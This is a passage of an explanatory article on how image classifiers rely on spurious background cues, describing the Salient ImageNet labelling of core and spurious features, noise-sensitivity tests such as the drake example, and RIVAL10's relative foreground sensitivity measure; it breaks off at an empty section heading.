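# Labelling core and spurious visual features, and comparing how much image models rely on spurious background cues

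## Core features, spurious features and what a sensitivity test measures

Image classifiers are programs that assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. Most are neural networks that learn the task from example images, and they often recognise an object partly by what usually surrounds it. ResNet-50, a widely used network, correctly classifies 95.4% of photographs of the class "drake", the male duck. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2022) added random noise to the water in such photographs, faint enough that a person could still make out everything in the picture. The network's accuracy fell by more than 40 percentage points. The same noise on parts of the bird, such as its head, lowered accuracy by less than 5 points.

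The 95.4% alone does not show how much the water mattered, and in some applications this kind of dependence is harmful. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) describes a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that had learned to recognise hospital systems, for example by a metal token on the scan. It did poorly on scans from hospitals outside its training data.

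### Core and spurious features

Singla and Feizi call a visual feature core for a class if it is always part of the object that the class names, and spurious if it tends to appear with the object but is not part of it. At first they told the crowd workers who did the labelling that a feature is spurious if removing it would not change the label. Workers then marked "limbs" as spurious for "dog", since a dog is still recognisable when its legs are out of sight. Defining core features as parts of the object avoids this problem, but it also means that a core feature need not be necessary for recognising the object.

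There is a more formal version, with a label L, core features C and spurious features S. S and L are correlated, but the correlation disappears for anyone who knows C:

P(L | C, S) = P(L | C)

If a drake's bill, head and plumage are visible, the water adds nothing to identifying it. Singla and Feizi concede that even this account is incomplete, because real data contain other confounding factors. Photographs also do not always show the core features. In an example from Singla and colleagues, a matchstick lies mostly outside the frame, but a network still names it correctly because it responds to the flame. The same network mistook a fireboat for an airship, apparently because of a cloudy sky. Spurious features can therefore help or hurt, and labelling a feature spurious does not by itself show which it will do.

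A feature is core or spurious only in relation to a particular class. Singla and colleagues found a network unit that seems to respond to mountains, which is spurious for "ski", "marmot" and "alpine ibex" but core for "volcano" and "valley". Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) give similar examples in *Spuriosity Rankings*. Water is spurious for "otter" but not for "lakeshore", and flowers are core for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly". Spurious features don't have to be in the background. Fingers are spurious for "band aid" and food is spurious for "plate", though both may be in the middle of the picture.

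Definitions of spurious features differ. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, say that a proper definition is difficult and distinguish correlated, spurious and harmful features. A bird feeder is a correlated feature for "hummingbird" if it often appears with hummingbirds but also appears without them. It becomes spurious only when a classifier learns to treat it as a sign of the class, and harmful when the feeder alone, without a bird, is enough to make the classifier predict "hummingbird". A feature can therefore be spurious for one classifier and merely correlated for another. Singla and Feizi's definition does not depend on the classifier, although they look for features only among those that a network has learned.

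### From features to class scores

The photographs come from ImageNet, a public collection that covers 1,000 classes, including dog breeds, vehicles and household objects. A random guess therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The training set has 1.28 million labelled images, about 1,300 per class.

A network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the output of the layer before. The last layer but one, the penultimate layer, ends up with a fairly short list of numbers (2,048 of them in ResNet-50). The final layer only weighs these numbers and adds them up. For an image x, the score of class k is

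f_k(x) = Σ_j w_kj φ_j(x) + b_k

where φ_j(x) is the activation of unit j in the penultimate layer, w_kj is the weight that links this unit to class k, and b_k is a constant. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Each unit j is a neural feature, and the product w_kj φ_j(x) is the amount it contributes to the score. The mountain unit can have a large weight for "volcano" and another for "ski". Nothing in the sum distinguishes a weight that ties an object to one of its own parts from a weight that ties it to the scenery. People have to supply that distinction.

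People can label a unit's feature as core or spurious only if they can tell what the unit responds to, which is hard in ordinary networks. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) altered a photograph until its penultimate-layer activations nearly matched those of a completely different photograph, though the image had hardly changed visibly. When they searched for an image that would maximize a single unit's activation, they often got patterns that meant nothing to a human viewer.

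Adversarial training improves matters. It is a defence against adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small to notice that nevertheless make a network give a wrong answer. Standard training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the average error, or loss, small on the training images. Adversarial training does the same for the worst slightly altered version of each image:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε} L_θ(x + δ, y) ]

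Here y is the correct label, L_θ is the loss, δ is the alteration and ε limits its size. People are insensitive to such small changes, so training a network to be insensitive to them too pushes it towards features closer to those that people use. The resulting robust models are slightly less accurate, but Engstrom and colleagues found that an image that maximises the activation of one of the models' units usually shows something recognisable.

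For this reason, Singla and Feizi used a robust ResNet-50 to get the neural features that people labelled. The drake test, however, applied those labels to a standard network, which may have learned different features. The large drop suggests that the two networks share the cue, but the labelling would miss a cue that only the standard network had learned.

### The kinds of model compared

Nearly all the networks in these studies are convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network, such as a ResNet, slides small filters across the image and combines local patterns into larger ones layer by layer. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others.

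Researchers can train either design in several ways. Supervised training uses images and their class labels, while self-supervised training uses only the images. The self-supervised method SimCLR, for example, trains a network to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same photograph. A network trained this way doesn't output class scores, so researchers freeze its features and train one linear layer on them with labelled ImageNet images.

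Image-text models learn from images and their captions. The best known is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). One part of CLIP, which can be a ResNet or a transformer, turns images into vectors, and another does the same for texts. Each training batch contains N images and their N texts. CLIP learns to identify the N true pairs among the N × N possible ones by making the vectors of true pairs similar and those of false pairs dissimilar.

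This allows zero-shot classification, which needs no labelled examples of the task. The user writes a text for each class, such as "A photo of a drake", and CLIP picks the class whose text vector is closest to the image vector. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50 without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

Models in these groups usually differ in more than one way. A zero-shot CLIP model and a supervised ResNet have different training data and training tasks, and CLIP computes class scores from sentences, while the ResNet uses learned weights. Researchers also use CLIP in different ways. Singla and colleagues tested it zero-shot, averaging over eight caption templates per class, whereas Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, trained a linear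 layer on its frozen features. Among the transformers in the latter study, the original ViT models were trained on a larger version of ImageNet, while the DeiT models were trained only on the standard version, with heavily altered images to compensate. These differences matter when a study attributes a result to "transformers" or to "CLIP".

### What a disturbance can show

Tests like the one on the drake assume, as Singla and colleagues state, that noise in a region should change nothing if the model does not use the region's content. So if noise in a region lowers accuracy, the model uses that region.

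A small drop in accuracy does not prove that a model ignores a region. In the drake test, the noise covered one feature at a time, so a network could perhaps still recognise the bird by its body when the noise was on its head. The noise was also weak, and a network that tolerates noise well will show small drops everywhere, whatever it relies on. Later studies therefore divide the gap between the two accuracies by the largest gap possible for a model with that general robustness, as Moayeri, Pope and colleagues do in their relative foreground sensitivity.

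A large drop in accuracy is also ambiguous. Noisy water rarely or never appears in the network's training data, so its errors may come partly from the strangeness of the image. Singla and Feizi chose to add noise rather than black regions out for this reason. Noise leaves the content visible and also occurs in camera images, while ImageNet networks have not been trained to handle large black patches. Wang and colleagues object that corrupting spurious regions still produces images unlike the models' training data.

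There are three main alternatives, and each measures something slightly different. One is to remove the object, as Moayeri, Singla and Feizi do in *Hard ImageNet* by replacing it with grey or with a piece of nearby background. If the network still names the missing object, it must be using something else in the picture. *Hard ImageNet* acknowledges that these images, too, are unlike anything in the training data.

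Wang and colleagues rank the unedited photographs of a class by how strongly its spurious features are present, and then compare accuracy at the two ends of the ranking. For otters, photographs taken in water come at one end and photographs taken on land at the other. Using unedited photographs avoids the concern about artificial images, but natural photographs that differ in one respect tend to differ in others. An otter on land may also be harder to see, which could affect accuracy too.

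Neuhaus and colleagues collect real photographs that show the cue without the object, such as bird feeders with no hummingbird, and count how often a classifier still predicts the class. This standard is demanding because the cue must be enough on its own to produce the prediction. The test would miss a cue that only affects the prediction when the bird is half hidden, although that cue would show up in a sorted set of hummingbird pictures. A model could therefore do well on one of these tests and badly on another without either test being wrong.

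### From whole backgrounds to learned features

Earlier researchers mostly worked with the background as a whole. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other images, either of the same class or of a random class. Both versions have the same rough cutout edges, so the difference in accuracy between them isolates the effect of a misleading background. Networks trained on ImageNet scored 6 to 14 points lower with random-class backgrounds than with same-class ones. ResNet-50, at the low end of that range, fell from 82.3% to 76.3%.

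Xiao and colleagues also found that networks trained only on backgrounds reached about 40 to 50% accuracy, where guessing gives 11%. For 87.5% of the objects, they could find a background that made a network answer with the background's class. Networks needed the background to classify about 35% of the images correctly. More accurate networks did better on backgrounds alone, but they also did better when the background was misleading. Xiao and colleagues did not treat all of this reliance on backgrounds as a fault, since people also use context, particularly when an object is blurred.

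Whole-background tests are still in use, and newer models still rely on background cues. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects into 1,137 scenes from which they had erased the original object, and varied how closely the new object's class was related to the old one. All 35 models lost accuracy steadily as the two classes became less related, with a drop of roughly 9 to 19 points from the nearest classes to the farthest. CLIP followed the same trend. Given only the emptied scenes, six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average. The steady decline depends on measuring relatedness by what image classifiers have learned; the curve has a different shape with distances from WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings.

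A sensitivity test does not identify which spurious cue a model relies on. It gives a single number for everything outside the object's outline, and it can miss a spurious feature inside or touching that outline, such as the food on a plate.

Other benchmarks did have named spurious cues, but people had to think of them first. In Waterbirds, for example, a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the land or water behind them is the designated spurious attribute. Singla and Feizi object that this approach requires someone to guess how a model might fail, and that it misses failures nobody guessed. Wang and colleagues add that no one can look through a million images at once, and that the patterns a person would pick out may differ from the ones a network uses. For example, in a benchmark for classifying hair colour in celebrity photographs, the designated spurious attribute was gender.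 Wang and colleagues found that some of the neural features that mattered most for each class responded to faces instead of hair, and that the images that activated these features most and least differed by race.

Labelling learned features reverses the order of work. The researchers first use a network's weights and activations to find which neural features contribute most to a class. People then look at a few images that strongly activate each feature and judge whether what they see is part of the object. Nobody has to foresee that water will matter for drakes, and a few images per feature are enough to cover a class with more than a thousand photographs. However, the procedure finds only what one robust network has learned. Singla and Feizi also warn that it may fail for signals with no definite place in the image, and they include gender and race among these. The hair-colour case suggests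 that race does sometimes show up, through skin.

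## Salient ImageNet: labelling a network's features as core or spurious

Singla and Feizi's procedure grew out of Barlow, a tool for explaining a classifier's mistakes that Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) described in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*. Barlow runs the images of a class through a robust ResNet-50, which gives 2,048 neural features per image, and records whether the classifier under study classified each image correctly. It keeps the 20 features whose values carry the most information about failure and builds a decision tree from them, at most three levels deep. Each leaf of the tree is a group of images, such as purses with a low value of feature 1456. The groups that matter have a high error rate and contain a large share of all the errors.

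A standard ResNet-50 misclassified 30.9% of the training images of purses. Feature 1456 seems to respond to buckles, and the error rate rose to 41.8% on images where it was weak. Those images accounted for 64% of the errors. A buckle is part of a purse, so the network relied too heavily on a core feature. For the Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed of dog, the feature linked to errors was a collar, which is spurious. The network's "Rhodesian ridgeback" predictions were wrong 20.9% of the time overall, and 31.8% of the time when the collar feature was weak.

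Barlow looks for features that carry information about a network's errors, so it finds nothing if the network makes none. This would happen if a network correctly recognised every drake in the training set by the water around it. The 15 classes that Singla and Feizi illustrate suggest that this is a realistic concern for ImageNet. A spurious feature matters a great deal in all of them, yet the standard ResNet-50 is more than 95% accurate on 11. Singla and Feizi therefore ignored failures when selecting features and ranked each feature by how much it contributes to a class's score.

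### Scoring the features

The features come from a ResNet-50 trained adversarially with ε = 3. For each class k, Singla and Feizi took all the training images that this robust network assigned to k, rightly or wrongly, and averaged the activation of each neural feature over them. They then multiplied the average by the feature's weight for the class:

IV_kj = w_kj · φ̄_kj

Here φ̄_kj is the mean activation of feature j over the images assigned to class k, and IV_kj is the importance of the feature for that class. The formula follows from the sum that produces the class score. Averaging that sum over the same images gives

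mean of f_k = Σ_j IV_kj + b_k

so the importance values divide the average class score, apart from the constant, among the 2,048 features.

An invented example with only four features shows how the ranking works. Suppose these are the figures for "drake":

| Feature | Mean activation | Weight | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.20 |
| Water | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.05 |
| Plumage | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
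| Reeds | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |

Water ranks second, so someone would inspect it even if the network never made a mistake about drakes. Reeds rank last despite having the largest weight, because they rarely appear. If they appear in one photograph in 20, with an activation of 4.0, they add 8.0 to that photograph's score, more than the other three features together add to the score of an average photograph. The ranking favours features that are common across a class, so a strong cue that occurs in only a few images can fall outside the top five.

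The score also depends on only one class at a time. If water had the same weight for "goose" as for "drake", it would not help the network choose between them, but its importance for "drake" would still be 1.05.

Inspecting all 2,048 features for every class was impractical, so Singla and Feizi kept the five with the highest average importance for each class. They averaged over the images the network assigned to the class. Neuhaus and colleagues got the same five when they averaged over the images labelled as that class instead.

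### Activation maps and feature attacks

The next step is to find out what each selected feature responds to. The five images that activate it most, among those the robust network assigned to the class, give a first clue. But photographs of one class often have several things in common. In one example, the images all show sky, water and ground, and the feature could be responding to any of these. Singla and Feizi add two further visualisations for such cases.

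A neural activation map shows where in an image the activation comes from. Just before its penultimate layer, ResNet-50 has a coarse grid of values for every feature, with 7 × 7 cells for an image of the usual size. The activation of the feature is the average of its grid A_j:

φ_j(x) = (1/49) Σ_p,q A_j(p, q)

A cell with a high value therefore marks a part of the image that accounts for much of the activation. Singla and Feizi rescale the grid's values to run from 0 to 1 and enlarge the grid to the size of the image. This gives a soft mask m, in which each pixel has a value between 0 and 1 instead of being simply inside or outside it. For display, they lay the mask over the photograph as a heatmap, with red for the highest values. In the example with sky, water and ground, the red areas lay on the ground.

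A grid of 49 cells is too coarse to trace an object's outline, so a mask may extend past the object or cover only part of it. The rescaling also makes the highest value 1 in every image, even one that hardly contains the feature, so a mask means little unless the activation is high.

Heatmaps can be ambiguous too. For one feature, the red area covered both a cougar and some wires, which leaves open whether the feature is core or spurious for "cougar". A feature attack can settle this. It alters the photograph so as to raise the activation as far as possible:

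max_(‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ) φ_j(x + δ)

Starting from the original photograph, a program calculates how each pixel affects the feature's activation, then adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase it. Singla and Feizi repeat this step 25 times, with the limit ρ set to 500. With the cougar, the attack amplified the wires, so the feature responds to wires.

A limit of 500 is far larger than the alterations of size 3 used to train the network. The method still works because the features of robust networks stay meaningful well outside that range, as Engstrom and colleagues found. They also found that attacking a given unit brings out the same concept whatever the starting image. Feature attacks are the step that depends most on a robust network, since activation maps are also available for ordinary networks.

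The map and the attack make up for each other's weaknesses. A map locates the feature in a real photograph, but the highlighted area may cover several things. An attack brings out the pattern itself but changes pixels all over the picture, so it does not isolate a region. In the Barlow paper, Singla and colleagues describe a feature for a monkey whose heatmaps fell on the body in one photograph, the tail in another and the face in a third, while the attack amplified the limbs and the tail.

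Some features are hard to interpret even with both. For one feature of the great white shark, crowd workers in the Barlow study gave descriptions as different as "structure", "triangle" and "psychedelic colors".

### The crowd study

Labelling all 1,000 classes would have been expensive, so Singla and Feizi selected 232. For both a standard and a robust ResNet-50, they listed the 50 classes with the highest accuracy and the 50 with the lowest, once with images grouped by correct label and once with images grouped by the network's prediction. They then merged the four lists. Five features per class gave 1,160 class-feature pairs. Because the classes were chosen for unusually high or low accuracy, the share of them with spurious features may not hold for ImageNet as a whole.

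Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged each pair. One side of the screen showed the feature with the five images, their heatmaps and their feature attacks. The other side described the class with its name, a broader category, a definition, Wikipedia links and three more photographs. Workers decided whether what was highlighted was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. They also had to give a reason and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

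Five workers judged every pair. A feature counted as core if at least three chose "main object", and as spurious if at least three chose the other two answers, in any combination. A feature has the same status in the dataset whether the workers split three to two or all agreed.

Singla and Feizi admitted only workers who had completed at least 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of 95% or more, and they rejected short or generic reasons. 205 people took part. At 10 cents an answer, five answers for each of the 1,160 pairs come to about $580, which is very little for a dataset covering 232 classes.

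The workers' reasons indicate what they looked at. They were told to use the heatmaps and to turn to the feature attacks only when the heatmaps were unclear. They wrote "highlighted", the study's word for the heatmaps, more than 1,200 times, and "amplified", its word for the attacks, only 29 times. In one easy case, a feature of the barn spider, all five workers answered "main object", mostly because the red areas lay on the legs. In a harder case like the cougar and the wires, getting the correct label depends on at least three of the five workers noticing that the heatmap is ambiguous and consulting the attack.

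The workers judged 1,000 of the features to be core and 160, from 93 classes, to be spurious. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five features were spurious. The robust network's strongest evidence for a space bar therefore came from other parts of the image, and one of the five features responds to the other keys.

Some features are spurious for several classes. For example, a unit that responds to tree branches is spurious for both the titi, a monkey, and the junco, a bird. Singla and Feizi regard it as a source of confusion between the two classes.

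### From 5 images to 65

Five images are enough to identify a feature but too few to measure accuracy. For each class-feature pair, Singla and Feizi therefore selected the 65 images that activated the feature most, about 5% of the roughly 1,300 training images with that class label. They used the activation maps of these images as masks, without drawing or correcting any by hand. Each mask is called core or spurious according to how the workers had labelled the feature.

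This assumes that the feature responds to the same thing in the 65th image as in the first. Singla and Feizi tested this in a second crowd study of the 160 spurious features. For each feature, five workers compared the heatmaps of the five highest-ranked images with those of the five lowest-ranked among the 65, and judged whether both sets focused on the same thing. A majority judged that they did for 152 features (95%).

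Comparing the two ends is an efficient check, but it leaves out the 55 images in between. The study also did not include the 1,000 core features. A positive answer confirms only that the heatmaps are consistent, because the workers did not vote again on whether the feature was spurious.

The dataset, Salient ImageNet, has 52,521 images, about 226 per class. With 65 images for each of 1,160 pairs, there are 75,400 masks, which means many images have more than one. A user can raise the number of images per pair above 65 as long as the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked images still show the same thing. The team later extended the labels to all 1,000 classes. The University of Maryland's *Salient Imagenet Dataset* now lists 6,405,835 masks, five for every training image, including images that barely activate the feature.

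### Cues that the labels leave out

The search covers only five features per class, which the results suggest is too few. Every importance rank from 1 to 5 yielded at least 19 spurious features, and ranks 4 and 5 yielded more than the ranks above them. Singla and Feizi say that a thorough analysis may need more than five. The five features can also be near-duplicates, and Neuhaus and colleagues say this is why the labelling missed the bird feeder as a spurious feature for "hummingbird".

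Workers can label only what a heatmap or a feature attack makes visible, so they may miss the style of a photograph, as well as gender and race. Singla and colleagues had 14 machine-learning practitioners try out Barlow, and one suspected that the network did well on water jugs only if the photographs were professional or had a clean background. A heatmap can mark a clean background but not a professional look, which has no specific location in the image.

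The one network behind all the labels is also not very accurate. Neuhaus and colleagues measured its ImageNet accuracy at 57.9%, far below the original ResNet-50's, which makes it more likely that some cues are missing. The cues it does have are less doubtful, since Neuhaus and colleagues found that spurious features from a robust network mostly affect ordinary classifiers too.

More recent methods need fewer people to describe features. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose a concept that a unit might respond to, and an image generator produce pictures of that concept. The unit's activation on the pictures scores the proposal, and the language model uses the scores to propose better concepts over ten rounds. For units in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, pictures of the final concept activated the unit more strongly than control images did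 in 97% of comparisons, against 88% for the best earlier method they tested.

However, naming a feature does not determine whether it is core or spurious. Someone still has to decide, for example, that fingers are not part of a band aid. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) moves this decision to an earlier stage, by comparing a network's units with lists of concepts that a class should involve, such as "thick fur" and "powerful paws" for the brown bear, and with spurious concepts. The result depends on the quality of the lists, much as Singla and Feizi's result depends on the votes.

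### The noise test and the drake

The masks make it possible to disturb one feature at a time and see how a classifier reacts. For an image x with mask m, Singla and Feizi compute

x* = x + σ (z ⊙ m)

Here z contains an independent random number for every value in the image, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and ⊙ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication of the noise and the mask. The noise has standard deviation σ where the mask is 1 and σ/2 where it is 0.5. Where the mask is 0, the image is unchanged. Most of the tests use σ = 0.25.

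Noise differs less from the networks' usual inputs than a black patch does, and an inaccurate mask matters less with noise. If a mask for water overlaps the duck's breast, blacking out the region would delete the breast, and a resulting error might have nothing to do with water. Noise leaves both the water and the breast visible, though noise on the breast can still cause some errors.

Workers labelled three of the five features for "drake" as core and two as spurious. Singla and Feizi tested a standard ResNet-50 on the 65 images for each feature, so that one image corresponds to about 1.5 percentage points:

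| Feature | Label | Drop at σ = 0.25 (points) | Size of noise | Drop with stronger noise (points) | Size of stronger noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 736 | core | 0.0 | 28.9 | 7.7 (σ = 0.55) | 55.6 |
| 1113 | core | 1.5 | 36.6 | 16.9 (σ = 0.45) | 60.4 |
| 1339 | core | 4.6 | 32.9 | 16.9 (σ = 0.45) | 54.7 |
| 925 | spurious | 41.5 | 47.5 | 72.3 (σ = 0.45) | 78.3 |
| 341 | spurious | 46.2 | 55.2 | 86.2 (σ = 0.45) | 89.6 |

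The comparison at σ = 0.25 is not quite fair, because water fills more of the picture than a duck's head does, and a larger mask adds more noise. The table gives the size of the noise as the ℓ₂ norm (length) of the whole change to the image, averaged over the images. It was 47.5 and 55.2 for the spurious features and 28.9 to 36.6 for the core ones.

Singla and Feizi therefore raised σ for the core features until their noise was at least about as large as the noise in the spurious features. The drops grew to between 7.7 and 16.9 points, still far below 41.5. For drakes, the difference in area explains only part of the gap.

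### How common the drake pattern is

Of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, 34 had one for which the drop in accuracy was at least 20 points larger than for a core feature of the same class. This criterion is lenient because it compares the spurious feature with the largest drop to the core feature with the smallest. It also uses σ = 0.25 for both features, without adjusting for area.

Figures for noise of similar size are available for 15 of the 34 classes. They are more mixed than Singla and Feizi suggest when they describe the trends as similar. In 11 of the 15 classes the spurious feature still causes the larger drop, and in seven of these the difference is at least 20 points. For the wok, the drop is 46.2 points for the spurious feature and 3.1 for the core one. For the house finch, the core feature causes the larger drop, 60.0 points compared with 24.6 for the spurious one. The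 core feature also causes the larger drop for the coucal and the jacamar, and for the bulbul the two drops differ by a single image.

Noise of equal size is not a neutral standard either, because the same amount of noise damages a smaller region more. At σ = 0.4 or above, it may hide details that remain visible at σ = 0.25. Some of the 34 classes show a clear dependence on a spurious feature under either comparison, while for others the answer depends on how one measures the noise.

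A spurious label does not show how much a standard network relies on the feature. Unit 925, one of the drake's two spurious features, is also spurious for the hippopotamus, the black swan, the American coot and the red-breasted merganser, all animals that people photograph in water. Adding noise to this feature lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by 27.7 points for the hippopotamus but by less than 5 for each of the other three.

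The robust network's ranking of features is also a poor guide to how much the standard network relies on them. The top-ranked feature for "bullet train" is spurious, but adding noise to it made the standard network classify only one fewer image correctly out of 65. For "sandbar", adding noise to a spurious feature that ranked only fifth lowered accuracy by 60 points.

All these tests leave the rest of the photograph intact, but a feature's effect can depend on how much else is visible. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, used Salient ImageNet to study features that lower the class score when the rest of the image is complete. The average contribution of such a feature fell almost linearly as more of the image became visible. A cue can therefore help a network when little of the object is visible but hinder it when the whole object is. A drop measured on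 complete photographs of drakes may not carry over to photographs in which the duck is half hidden.

### Core and spurious accuracy

To compare whole networks, Singla and Feizi combined the tests of single features into two figures. An image may have masks for several spurious features, so they first merge these masks by giving each pixel the highest value it has in any of them:

s(p, q) = max_j m_j(p, q), over the image's spurious masks

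They merge the core masks into a single mask c in the same way. Core accuracy is the accuracy that remains after noise in s, when ideally only the object is undisturbed. For one class k,

acc_C(k) = share of images x in D_S(k) for which the network answers k on x + σ (z ⊙ s)

where D_S(k) contains the 65 images for each of the class's spurious features, with duplicates counted once. The overall figure is the average over classes. Spurious accuracy works the same way with the mask c and the images for the core features. A network that goes by the object should have a high core accuracy and a low spurious accuracy.

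Singla and Feizi tested four standard convolutional networks: ResNet-50, a wider version of it, and a medium-sized and a large EfficientNet. At every noise level, each network lost about as much accuracy from noise in the spurious regions as from noise in the core regions. They conclude that none of the four distinguishes much between an object and its surroundings. They say this is expected because ordinary training supplies only the class label, not the part of the image the label refers to.

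A network can be equally accurate on two classes but depend on their surroundings to very different degrees, which the averages don't show. One network classified every image of both "triumphal arch" and "ostrich" correctly when there was no noise. With very strong noise in the spurious regions (σ = 2.0), its accuracy was still about 40% on triumphal arches but close to zero on ostriches.

The similarity between the two drops is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two accuracies are measured on different images. Core accuracy can be measured only on the 93 classes that have spurious masks, whereas 229 of the 232 classes have core masks. Even within one class, the photographs with the most prominent water are not necessarily those with the most prominent heads, and a network may be less accurate on one set before any noise is added. Singla and Feizi partly account for this by reporting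 the drop from each set's own starting accuracy. But they did not match the size of the noise in this comparison, so equal drops do not establish that the networks give equal weight to both kinds of region.

The masks are also imprecise. In later work on the dataset, Singla and colleagues show a spurious mask that centres on the background but also covers much of the object. When noise is added under such a mask, core accuracy may drop because the object itself is damaged. Core masks often miss part of the object, so noise in them leaves intact some of what a network could use. Both faults push the two accuracies closer together, which would make even a network that relies mainly on objects appear to rely about equally on core and spurious regions. For their ranking of 42 models, Singla and colleagues therefore enlarged the core masks, treated everything outside them as spurious and measured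 both accuracies on the same images.

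## RIVAL10: hand-drawn masks and a normalised noise test

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) avoided imprecise masks by paying people to outline the objects. Their dataset, RIVAL10, has about 26,500 ImageNet photographs, each with a mask for the whole object. Researchers can therefore add noise to either the object or the background, and measure accuracy in both cases on the same photographs. The masks also don't depend on what any network has learned.

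Hand-drawn masks are expensive, so RIVAL10 covers only 20 ImageNet classes. Moayeri and colleagues paired these to make ten classes: bird, car, cat, deer, dog, equine, frog, plane, ship and truck. The ten match the classes of CIFAR-10, an older benchmark of very small images. Some of the class names fit their pairs only loosely. The "deer" are gazelles and impalas, which are antelopes, and all the birds are goldfinches or house finches.

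RIVAL10 has no labels for spurious features. The foreground object corresponds roughly to the core features, and the background is everything else in the photograph. Like the earlier whole-background tests, RIVAL10 therefore cannot show which cue a model relies on.

Workers also marked which of 18 attributes each object has, such as a beak, wheels or floppy ears, and outlined them. They marked 112,707 attributes in total, a little over four per image. Seven of the 18, including "hairy" and "metallic", describe the whole object and reuse its mask. A linear classifier given only an image's list of attributes predicts the correct class 93.3% of the time.

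### Checking the workers

Moayeri and colleagues tested workers on the task itself, whereas Singla and Feizi selected them by their past approval ratings. Candidates marked attributes in 20 images for which the researchers already had the answers. To pass, they needed at least 0.75 in both precision (the share of their marks that were correct) and recall (the share of the attributes present that they had marked). Of the 218 people who took the test, 90 passed, and 39 people did the main work.

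To qualify for drawing masks, workers had to pass a second test. They had to draw five masks with an average intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.7 against reference masks. IoU is the area two masks share divided by the area they cover together.

About one image in 20 in the main task was a hidden check with a known answer. On these checks, the masks averaged 0.81 precision, 0.84 recall and 0.745 IoU. Two masks of equal size with an IoU of 0.745 share about 85% of their area, so the outlines are good but not exact. Because workers drew the masks in a separate round, they could also remove attributes that someone had marked by mistake.

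### The noise test

For an image x with object mask m, the two disturbed versions are

x_fg = clip(x + n ⊙ m)

x_bg = clip(x + n ⊙ (1 − m))

The mask is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and n contains independent normal random numbers with standard deviation σ. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and "clip" sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1.

Moayeri and colleagues used seven evenly spaced noise levels, from σ = 30/255 (about 0.12) to 210/255 (about 0.82). Most of Singla and Feizi's tests used 0.25, which is close to the second-lowest level. At the highest level, more than half the pixel values in a mid-grey area end up at 0 or 1. Each model had about 350,000 trials, with ten random noise draws per level for each of about 5,000 test images.

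As in the drake test, equal noise per pixel means more total noise in the larger region, so Moayeri and colleagues repeated the experiment with noise of equal total size (ℓ₂ norm) in both regions. The differences between models stayed almost the same, so they are unlikely to be caused by how much of the picture the objects fill.

### Relative foreground sensitivity

Let a_bg be a model's accuracy with noise in the background and a_fg its accuracy with noise on the object. A model that relies mainly on the object should have a high a_bg and a low a_fg. But the raw gap between them also depends on how robust the model is to noise in general. If noise barely affects the model, both accuracies will be high and the gap small, even if nearly all of its few errors come from noise on the object. The gap will also be small if the model fails under noise anywhere in the image, because both accuracies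 will be low.

Moayeri and colleagues therefore compare the gap with the largest one that the model could have had. Write ā for the mean of the two accuracies, so that one of them is ā + d and the other ā − d. Neither can exceed 1 or fall below 0, so d can be at most ā or 1 − ā, whichever is smaller. The gap is 2d, and its largest possible value is 2·min(ā, 1 − ā). Relative foreground sensitivity is the ratio of the two:

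RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2·min(ā, 1 − ā))

It ranges from −1 to 1. A positive value means that noise on the object reduces performance more than noise in the background, and a negative value means the opposite.

Three invented models show the effect of the denominator:

| Model | a_bg | a_fg | Gap (points) | ā | Largest possible gap (points) | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 20 | 80% | 40 | 0.50 |
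| B | 98% | 94% | 4 | 96% | 8 | 0.50 |
| C | 50% | 30% | 20 | 40% | 80 | 0.25 |

A and B get the same score although A's gap is five times as large. When ā is above one half, the formula can be rewritten with error rates, where e = 1 − a:

RFS = (e_fg − e_bg) / (e_fg + e_bg)

Model A makes errors on 30% of images with noise on the object and 10% with noise in the background, while model B makes errors on 6% and 2%. Both make three times as many errors when the noise is on the object, which corresponds to an RFS of 0.5. Model C has the same raw gap as A, 20 percentage points, but its gap could have been four times as large.

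The error rates include mistakes that a model would have made without any noise, and these pull RFS towards zero. Suppose noise on the object adds 10 percentage points of error and noise in the background adds 2. A model that starts with 1% error ends up with 11% and 3%, which gives an RFS of 0.57. A model that starts with 6% ends up with 16% and 8%, which gives an RFS of only 0.33, even though the noise adds the same amount of error. So RFS doesn't fully correct for differences in accuracy without noise, although it does correct for general robustness to noise.

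### The models and the test images

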